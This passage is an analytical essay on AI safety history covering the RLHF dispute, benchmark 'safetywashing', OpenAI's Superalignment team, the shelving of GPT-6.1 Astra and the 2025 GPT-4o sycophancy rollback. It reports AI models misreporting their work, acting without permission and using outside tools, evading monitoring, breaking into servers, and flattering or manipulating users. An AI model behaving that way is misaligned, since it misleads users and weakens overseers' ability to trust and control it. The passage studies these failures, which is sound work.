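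The remedies Christiano had in mind included amplification, in which AI assistants would help people judge work too complicated for them to judge alone, and debate, in which two AI systems would argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Both rely on learning from expensive human judgement, which most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought was impractical for mundane reasons. RLHF was supposed to change their minds. He considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would make a more convincing demonstration.

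The result was *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which dealt with simulated robots and Atari games. It addressed the worry about cost by showing that 5,000 human judgements took roughly five hours, or about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage. Christiano had hoped to finish a first version for language models in early 2018, but the team, by then led by Geoffrey Irving, finished it in 2019. They also had to build a lot of infrastructure for training and running the models.

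### The charge and Christiano's defence

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. The argument about RLHF then became much more heated. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) described concrete alignment work as a dilemma for anyone worried about extinction, because it may be the only way to get safe systems but may also speed up the outcome it is meant to prevent.

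Christiano defended his work in a 2023 essay on the impact of RLHF research. He said RLHF was not yet very important to companies' revenue, because training on good examples alone worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more important. He also thought holding it back could backfire, because people would underestimate what models could do, invest less for a while, and then catch up abruptly once they noticed. He expected most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones, so he preferred slow, visible progress to a late jump.

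The essay's most relevant argument for operational safety work is about engineering skill. Christiano wrote that the alternative to RLHF seemed to be a community that "deliberately avoids any problems that would be helpful for making AI systems useful". Such a community might do no engineering, and would then struggle to put even good safety methods into practice. He complained that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, often dismissed plans as too complicated to work despite having little experience of getting things to work. This is a good argument for applied work in general but a weaker one for RLHF, because people can learn engineering on projects that do less for sales.

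Christiano asked researchers to explain which important failure a project would address, and did not claim that RLHF was automatically safety work. He liked projects such as getting correct answers in areas where people cannot easily check them. He himself pointed out that safety-minded people had helped to train large language models in the first place, which he considered a stronger complaint than the usual one.

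One difficulty with his defence is that if others would have built RLHF a year or two later, Christiano's group did little to make today's chatbots safer, just as it did little to accelerate AI. The remaining benefit would be an earlier start on the harder problems. A commenter under the essay made roughly this point, recalling that people working on RLHF used to say both that it would not matter commercially and that nobody else was likely to do it.

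Starting early on RLHF helped less than Christiano had hoped. He admitted in the same discussion that he had expected debate and similar methods to begin working on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. So for some years there was little progress on the methods meant to follow RLHF. RLHF did at least show people where human feedback fails, which was one of his reasons for building it.

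### How many weeks?

Unusually, both sides of the dispute in the comments gave numbers. The same commenter guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mostly because of RLHF, and that total investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion. On those guesses, the increase was 2% to 5%.

Christiano had objected to the $10 billion at first, but he was probably happy to accept it as a share of so large a total. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. These figures are close to what one would get by assuming that progress is proportional to spending, with some allowance for diminishing returns, since 2% to 5% of a year is between one week and two and a half. He estimated the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks.

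The commenter replied that this money did more harm per dollar than most AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building AGI, and suggested multiplying by three to five. That turns one or two weeks into three to ten weeks. The commenter's own total was eight to sixteen weeks, with the rest coming from the chance that ChatGPT had made a very large difference to the race between companies and from further investment that the first $10 billion might attract. More companies in the race would also make regulation harder, and the commenter was especially unhappy to see Google and Microsoft in it.

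All of these inputs are uncertain. Another participant thought the investment total was far too high. If four large technology companies each put $50 billion into AI in a year and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar on salaries, each would have to hire about 55,000 people at $300,000. Each company's entire workforce was only roughly 100,000 to 200,000. This participant guessed that all the major companies together invested $50 billion. The $10 billion would be a fifth of that total, so either ChatGPT had a much larger effect than the 2% to 5% estimate, or the $10 billion was also too high.

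Christiano's highest figure was four weeks, and the critic's lowest was eight. Whether losing even sixteen weeks would matter much depends on what people would have done with them. Christiano said that little work on reducing AI risk was being done each week in 2018, and that an earlier public awakening might even have helped. Someone who expects the last few months before AGI to be the most valuable for safety work would mind losing those months much more, but it isn't obvious that a delay in 2022 would have made that final period longer.

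The estimates also attribute ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which was the main point of disagreement. Christiano thought most of that success came from the chat format, free and easy access, and several years of progress that the public had not noticed. He expected that a version trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar reception. InstructGPT offers a partial check, because contractors preferred the full version about 73% of the time to a model of the same size whose training stopped after step 1. That is a clear improvement, but it is smaller than the 85% preference over plain GPT-3, and side-by-side preferences are weak evidence of how many people will sign up.

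### The evidence from Bing

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, known by its internal name, Sydney, was soon hostile to some users. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had licensed a powerful model from OpenAI, had not received the human feedback data behind ChatGPT, and had rushed the product out after training it only on examples, a simpler method than RLHF. The programmer Simon Willison shared some of these suspicions but called the comment speculation. Branwen later added a note that Sydney had been confirmed as GPT-4 without RLHF.

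Christiano's critic emphasized this example, calling a strong model with the next best training available after RLHF "economically unviable". On this reading, a large company needed RLHF to turn such a model into a product it could sell.

Other people in the discussion were less convinced. Sydney could search the web, which ChatGPT could not, and some users planted text online for it to find. One commenter thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that two earlier models without RLHF did not. The products differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much RLHF contributed. Sydney's behavior does suggest that a company would have needed something like RLHF, or much more careful training on examples, before releasing such a model to the public.

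Fixing a chatbot that threatens people makes it both safer and easier to sell, so the fix is both safety work and capabilities work. This makes Sydney, Bing's chatbot, an awkward example for the critics. If they are right that RLHF would have prevented its behaviour, then RLHF would also have protected Bing's users.

### Measuring the overlap

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried to replace this kind of argument with a measurement. It examined whether the benchmarks researchers use to show progress on safety measure anything besides a model's capability. If a benchmark mostly tracks capability, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as a safety improvement, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

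They first tested 26 chat models on a dozen benchmarks of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Models that do well on one of these tend to do well on the others. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and became each model's capabilities score. Finally, they ranked the models on each safety benchmark and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. The benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, which gives some idea of what counts as high.

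| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that suit human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Winning votes from the public | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
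| Resisting one automated method of getting round safeguards | TAP | −42.8% |
| Not repeating back the answer a user prefers | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. These included the two tests of human preference, which is what RLHF optimises, and the two datasets they examined from research on overseeing systems cleverer than their overseers. This counts against Christiano's plan in particular, since that research was the harder work that RLHF was supposed to make possible. Ren and colleagues think that researchers should leave such properties to improve with scale and concentrate on problems that will persist or get worse.

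That advice makes some sense for a researcher choosing a topic, but the correlations cannot show that work on human preferences was worthless for safety. They compare finished models with one another. They do not compare a model before a safety technique with the same model afterwards. InstructGPT is a clear counterexample to reading them that way, because its smallest version beat a model more than a hundred times its size on human preference. And if every developer uses similar training, the training will account for little of the difference between their models even when it has improved all of them. Capability will account for more. (There is a fair reply to this: Ren and colleagues found that some of the best models without chat training outscored many chat models on MT-Bench.)

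The calibration results in "Safetywashing" illustrate the problem. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a popular measure that combines calibration with accuracy, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, while a measure of calibration error alone has a correlation of only 20.1%. "Safetywashing" accepts that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, but still prefers to avoid it, because researchers and companies tend to forget such conditions once a benchmark becomes popular.

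A high correlation also doesn't measure how much harm a property prevents. To protect its patients, a hospital that uses a chatbot this year needs to know how often that chatbot makes things up, even though next year's model will probably do better.

Low or negative correlations need just as much care, and Ren and colleagues say that a low figure does not make a benchmark good. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. In the paper's version of the score, a model that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. The safest of 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with the second-lowest result on a difficult science test, so some of its apparent safety may be incompetence.

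Wang and colleagues also found that the relation with capability can depend on the choice of metric and of models. In R-Judge, a model has to say whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Under one metric, R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. Under another, which counts only how often the model recognises harmless records, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 across the first nine models tested. Two of the safety tests seemed to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but this pattern disappeared across 18 models. The 2024 study used more than 18 models, but its individual percentages are probably less precise than they look when given to one decimal place.

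### What happened afterwards

Christiano's prediction that RLHF, or something like it, would spread has held up well. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) chose 53 models that developers had trained to follow instructions, from 31 families. Not all such training is RLHF, and some of these developers were surely copying ChatGPT, so this doesn't prove that the method would have spread without OpenAI. But it is hard to believe, given how many developers took it up, that a few safety researchers could have kept the idea out of use for long by declining to work on it.

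The critics were right about competition, since Google and Microsoft did race and many other companies joined them. But nobody can rerun 2022 without RLHF, so the estimates of a few weeks or a few months remain guesses. Christiano later made his own "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days and put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten.

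Both sides expected human feedback to reward answers that look good but aren't, and this has proved a problem in products. User ratings helped make ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025. RLHF is not the only cause, since Ren and colleagues found that sycophancy rose with capability almost as strongly in models without chat training. But a company that trains on approval can easily make sycophancy worse, and the people running the product are best placed to notice.

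The charge continued after the dispute over ChatGPT. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, still held that much alignment work, although well-intentioned, "speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities". He would rather see people work on institutions, norms, laws and education, so his version of the argument favours sociotechnical work over technical work.

There is little direct evidence on whether the label still puts people off applied safety work, since counts of papers or jobs leave out the projects that people decided against. The paper counts discussed earlier suggest that any effect is weak across the whole field, because most recent conference papers on safety come from people with no visible tie to the community where the accusation is common. Within that community, the label may well still influence who gets a grant or a mentor, and a young researcher who wants to improve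 a chatbot's behaviour might reasonably expect to have their loyalties questioned.

The question has also become more technical. Researchers who audit safety tests now routinely check them against measures of capability, as both of the 2026 studies did. This is healthier than arguing over motives. Ren and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers were presenting one part of the BBQ bias test as a safety result although it mainly measured ability. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. This matters to users because BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result that companies reported when they released a commercial model.

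## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the organisation around it

OpenAI expected that human feedback would soon not be enough, because people would be unable to supervise AI systems much cleverer than themselves. In July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out, it announced a research team, Superalignment, to work on this problem. The team lasted ten months. Its history complicates the claim that alignment research has undervalued operational and sociotechnical work, because here the people looking for a technical solution were the ones who lacked resources.

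### The plan

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the Superalignment team and wrote *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years, and said a solution would have to include evidence that would convince other researchers the problem was solved. This is one of the clearest examples of solution-seeking research from any company.

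The team did not intend to find the whole solution by hand. It wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research roughly as well as a person, then run that system on a huge amount of computing power to help align stronger ones. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, introduces the idea as building a trustworthy automated researcher and using it "to solve the rest of the problem". Getting to a trustworthy one would take three steps:

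1. Train it. Other AI systems would help people evaluate its work, much as in Christiano's amplification. The team would also study how a model carries over what it learns on tasks people can check to tasks they can't.
2. Validate it. Automated searches would look for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Stress-test the whole process. Researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that their methods caught the worst faults.

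The last two steps matter because an automated researcher with subtly wrong goals could pass those goals on to every system it helped align. The team had produced little public work on the third step by the time it ended. In their count of company safety papers, described earlier, Delaney and colleagues found only one on a model made to misbehave.

Sutskever and Leike called the problem "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited experts who had never worked on alignment to apply. Other OpenAI staff would continue to work on the safety of ChatGPT and on misuse, disinformation, bias, addiction and overreliance. Sutskever and Leike also wrote that managing the risks would require new institutions, and that OpenAI was consulting experts from other disciplines on related sociotechnical problems. But the consultation was meant to make the technical solutions take account of wider concerns.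 They did not explain in the announcement who could delay a launch, or who would decide if the team and a product group wanted the same chips.

Dividing the work this way was reasonable for a team of about 25 people, but it left the team's position inside the company dependent on goodwill.

### The promise of computing power

OpenAI promised its Superalignment effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, and the plan needed a lot of it.

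Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team said it never received anything close to 20%. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, and gave several possible interpretations. The table below shows each as a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
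|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Most of it at the end | 1% | 1% | 1% | 17% |

The team's share for the first year could therefore be anything from 1% to 20%. On the last reading, OpenAI might still have been on schedule when it closed the team. The promised amount would also become a smaller share of OpenAI's capacity as the company grew. If capacity doubled, 20% of the old total would be 10% of the new one. OpenAI could also have argued that work done elsewhere in the company counted, since it had announced that it expected many teams to contribute to superintelligence alignment.

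Kahn reports that, in practice, the team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. These refusals suggest, more strongly than the total does, that the people allocating chips did not feel bound by the public promise.

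All of these sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five of the sources supported his account. They disagreed about when the shortage began. One said it had existed from the start, but most said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its chips.

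The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a rough stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Nobody knows what those ideas would have produced, and the team had used only ten of its 48 months.

### What Leike asked for

Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached "a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024).

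Leike's complaint was only partly about his own research. He wrote that "safety culture and processes" had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his list of what deserved more of the company's attention: security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks), superalignment, confidentiality and societal impact. Superalignment is one of eight items, and most of the others are operational or sociotechnical.

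Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the team, pressed for better security before OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, relays his account that he received a formal warning for sharing a memo with the board about protecting the company's models from espionage. This is one side of a dispute, but it fits Leike's list.

Leike led a team that had defined its task as machine learning, yet he called for better processes when he left. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment researchers look down on operations. He may have come to value process partly because he had seen how its absence hurt his team.

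Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the company largely on operational grounds too. In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, they cited the work of releasing GPT-4 safely, improvements in abuse monitoring based on lessons from deployment, and the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI adopted in 2023 to handle risk more systematically. They also said they were fine with delaying releases to meet their safety bar. Kahn reads their plan as putting much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe.

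Both sides therefore claimed to support careful operations. They disagreed about whether OpenAI was operating carefully and how much research on future systems it should also fund.

Lawfare published a harsher interpretation, that OpenAI had apparently stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. But the evidence is also consistent with a company that took the risk seriously, cared more about its next launch, and was slow to give scarce chips to a team whose leader had just tried to remove the chief executive.

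### Whether firmer rules would have saved the team

The most obvious omission was a binding budget. OpenAI could have promised a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter, said which projects counted, and given the team first claim on the next quarter's chips whenever it provided less than promised. That would have ruled out the interpretation that nearly all the compute could arrive in the fourth year. However, executives can usually change a budget they set, so it binds them only if somebody else can enforce it.

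OpenAI's board seemed able to do that. It dismissed the chief executive, but the staff refused to accept the result. This is the best evidence against the idea that formal authority would have rescued Superalignment. A narrower power might have lasted better. For example, an official who could settle disputes over chips, or delay a launch until testing was finished, could have acted without threatening the whole company.

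Disclosure looks more promising because it takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to win a vote. If OpenAI had published the team's share of computing power every quarter, outsiders could have seen the gap by the end of 2023. They heard about it from anonymous sources after OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time also let the company take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

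OpenAI responded to the publicity, but not by supplying the missing chips. Later in May, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that the company had set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical decisions. Altman was to lead it, so it was hardly independent of him. When staff called for better whistleblower protection in June, the company cited this committee and an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Senator Schatz's office published a letter asking OpenAI whether it had the non-retaliation policies it required of its suppliers.

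A simpler explanation for the team's end is that it lost a contest for scarce chips, because products bring in revenue now and research on superintelligence does not. Research on institutions would not have changed that, and a group of social scientists at OpenAI would probably have had even less influence than a team led by a cofounder. Nor was new research needed to see that "20%" had to be defined, since a competent contract lawyer could have pointed it out. Perhaps OpenAI made the promise only because it was vague, in which case a stricter draft would have produced a smaller number or none.

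This explanation seems mostly right. Clear terms and regularly reported figures would probably have given the team some more chips, or at least brought the argument into the open while its leaders were still there. They would not have restored trust between Sutskever and Altman. The 2023 announcement neglected the organisation around the research, but the people who controlled the chips are more responsible for what followed.

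### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

By 2026 OpenAI had given safety tests more formal power. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that a model must pass the evaluation before the company's own staff can work with it. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was pausing some model work after finding that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks.

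Then, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the company's researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. The news came from the *Wall Street Journal*, where Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, described two ways in which the model was worse than its predecessor:

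- It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done.
- It pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The model was also better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold. Zeff calls it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who explained the decision to reporters, as wanting development to be safe whether a model is inside the company or in users' hands. Leike's team could not get extra chips in early 2024, but a poor result on an alignment test helped to stop a launch in 2026.

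Still, customers would have noticed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. An assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as an unsafe one, so in this case OpenAI's commercial interests at least partly matched the aims of its safety staff.

A harder test is a fault that users can't see, such as a loss of monitorability. Monitorability is how well a company can follow what a model is doing, partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. In September 2026 Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had deployed Astra after acknowledging that the model would be less monitorable and more prone to try to evade monitoring. The question comes from a critic, and OpenAI says it monitors everything Astra does, including its written reasoning. But the company still launched the model. The two decisions suggest that safety staff can stop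 a release when the product is visibly faulty, but don't show whether they can when only the company's own oversight suffers.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Three days after OpenAI confirmed the shelving, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on monitorability and on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, was independently investigating the same incident, and Korbak was its technical contact at OpenAI.

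*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) recounts that, according to the first reports, the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the Associated Press account carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company calls this a "breach of trust" and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gives no further details. OpenAI told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

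The three gave their side in an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while the work was going on.
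- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter says that he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

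They also denied leaking information about Astra's design to a news site, and pointed out that the resulting article had damaged their own work.

Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company that handles security incidents has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including safety researchers. But OpenAI calls its policies clear, while according to the letter the rules were changing during the investigation. If the letter is right, OpenAI asked an employee to work closely with outside investigators without deciding what he could tell them. That would be an ordinary operational failure, and a written procedure would have protected both OpenAI and Korbak.

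The dismissals are better evidence of how secure OpenAI's safety staff are in their jobs than of how the company regards their work. OpenAI had just given up a launch because of its alignment tests, which suggests that it takes safety work seriously. The three researchers nevertheless feared that colleagues would now hesitate to raise concerns or talk to outside experts. That could happen even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, since employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it themselves. Alignment tests become less useful if staff are reluctant to report bad results.

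Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI, among other things, to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to give outside auditors a place inside the company. They addressed the letter to three oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, now a committee of the board. Not For Private Gain (2026) explains that when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. Leike's team had no such rule to cite when it wanted chips. But dismissing a safety researcher over the handling of information may not count as a decision about safety.

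## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023, it left addiction, overreliance and other everyday problems with ChatGPT to the rest of its staff. A closely related problem became very public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and ChatGPT began to flatter users and agree with them far too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Researchers had been studying this fault, known as sycophancy, for years, so the case helps to show whether the company lacked research or failed to use it.

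### What researchers already knew

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argued that a model trained on human judgements might learn to produce work that appeals to its judges but is wrong. Ethan Perez and colleagues tested for this in 2022 with multiple-choice questions. When a user introduced themselves as holding a certain view on politics, philosophy or language research, the models tended to give the answer such a user would like.

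Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, wanted to know whether the same thing happened in real products. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks:

- They asked for comments on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution. The assistants were kinder if the user claimed to like the text or to have written it.
- They replied to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
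- They hesitantly suggested a wrong answer. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Meta's LLaMA 2 the worst affected and GPT-4 the least.
- They credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants often went along with it, although they could name the right poet when asked.

The 98% figure is for apologies, and an assistant can apologise without changing its answer. Still, all five assistants were sycophantic, and their developers had trained all of them with human feedback.

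Sharma and colleagues tested whether the feedback was responsible, using 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more polite, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, though people also favoured truthful answers. The bias was small, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6%, but training applies the bias repeatedly.

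They also used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had trained Claude 2 with. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because the plain correction could be as brief as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." The reward model usually scored a correction higher when it came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the false answer 45% of the time.

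Human feedback was not the whole cause. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and only some kinds of sycophancy increased after that. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saved versions of open models from five families. Versions trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training did. That further training includes imitating good answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

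The research closest to OpenAI's mistake came out in November 2024, five months before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage users' harmful urges and to claim that it had booked a flight when the booking had failed. In one experiment only 2% of users were easily led, and the model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. Williams and colleagues had designed some of the users to reward bad behaviour, so the study doesn't show how often real users would reward it. But it gave anyone planning to train on ratings from the public reason to check for side effects.

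### How the ratings changed the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is the fuller of the company's two accounts. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used several reward signals to score the model's answers on whether they were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave.

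The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how that can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the honest answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. The total score is a weighted average in which user ratings start with 20% of the weight, so the honest answer gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Engineers then consider two changes, each of which would add 15 percentage points to the weight of user ratings.

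| Changes adopted | Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Either one | 35% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Both | 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

An engineer who tests either change alone will see the honest answer score higher, even though the flattering answer scores higher when both changes are made. The order reverses once user ratings carry more than four-ninths (about 44%) of the weight. The flattering answer's final lead is only 0.05, but reinforcement learning repeatedly makes the higher-scoring answer more likely, so a small lead can change the model's behaviour a great deal. OpenAI's real system has more signals, which may not combine so simply.

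OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more simply that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who enjoys hearing praise for a business plan today may regret taking out a loan for it next year, but the thumbs-up button records only the first reaction.

### The decision to launch

The update went through four main checks before release. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), adds details from employees, who called the chosen version HH.

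| Check | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | HH was among the highest-scoring candidates |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it felt "slightly off" |
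| A/B tests, which give different users different versions | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred HH and were likelier to return each day |

None of these checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. The tests a model had to pass before release were mainly about people trying to misuse it, and were not designed to catch a model flattering a user who wanted honest advice.

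The A/B tests were also a poor check on this update. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings, so users were likely to rate it highly. Good ratings were therefore weak evidence that the new reward signal was safe.

The two accounts differ over what the testers said. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion never became a formal objection. But if the employees are right, the relevant experts had identified the fault before launch, and OpenAI had no rule that gave their opinion enough weight.

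OpenAI considered holding the update back but launched it because users seemed to like it. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results outweigh the testers' concerns. That judgment is easier to make in hindsight. If testers complain about every new version, a company can't cancel a launch whenever somebody says the model feels odd, and outsiders don't know how often these testers had been wrong. But OpenAI could have spent a few days finding out what was bothering them. It could probably have exposed the flattery by presenting a few dozen bad ideas to the old and new versions as the user's own.

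OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. Users complained almost at once, and one got ChatGPT to agree that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

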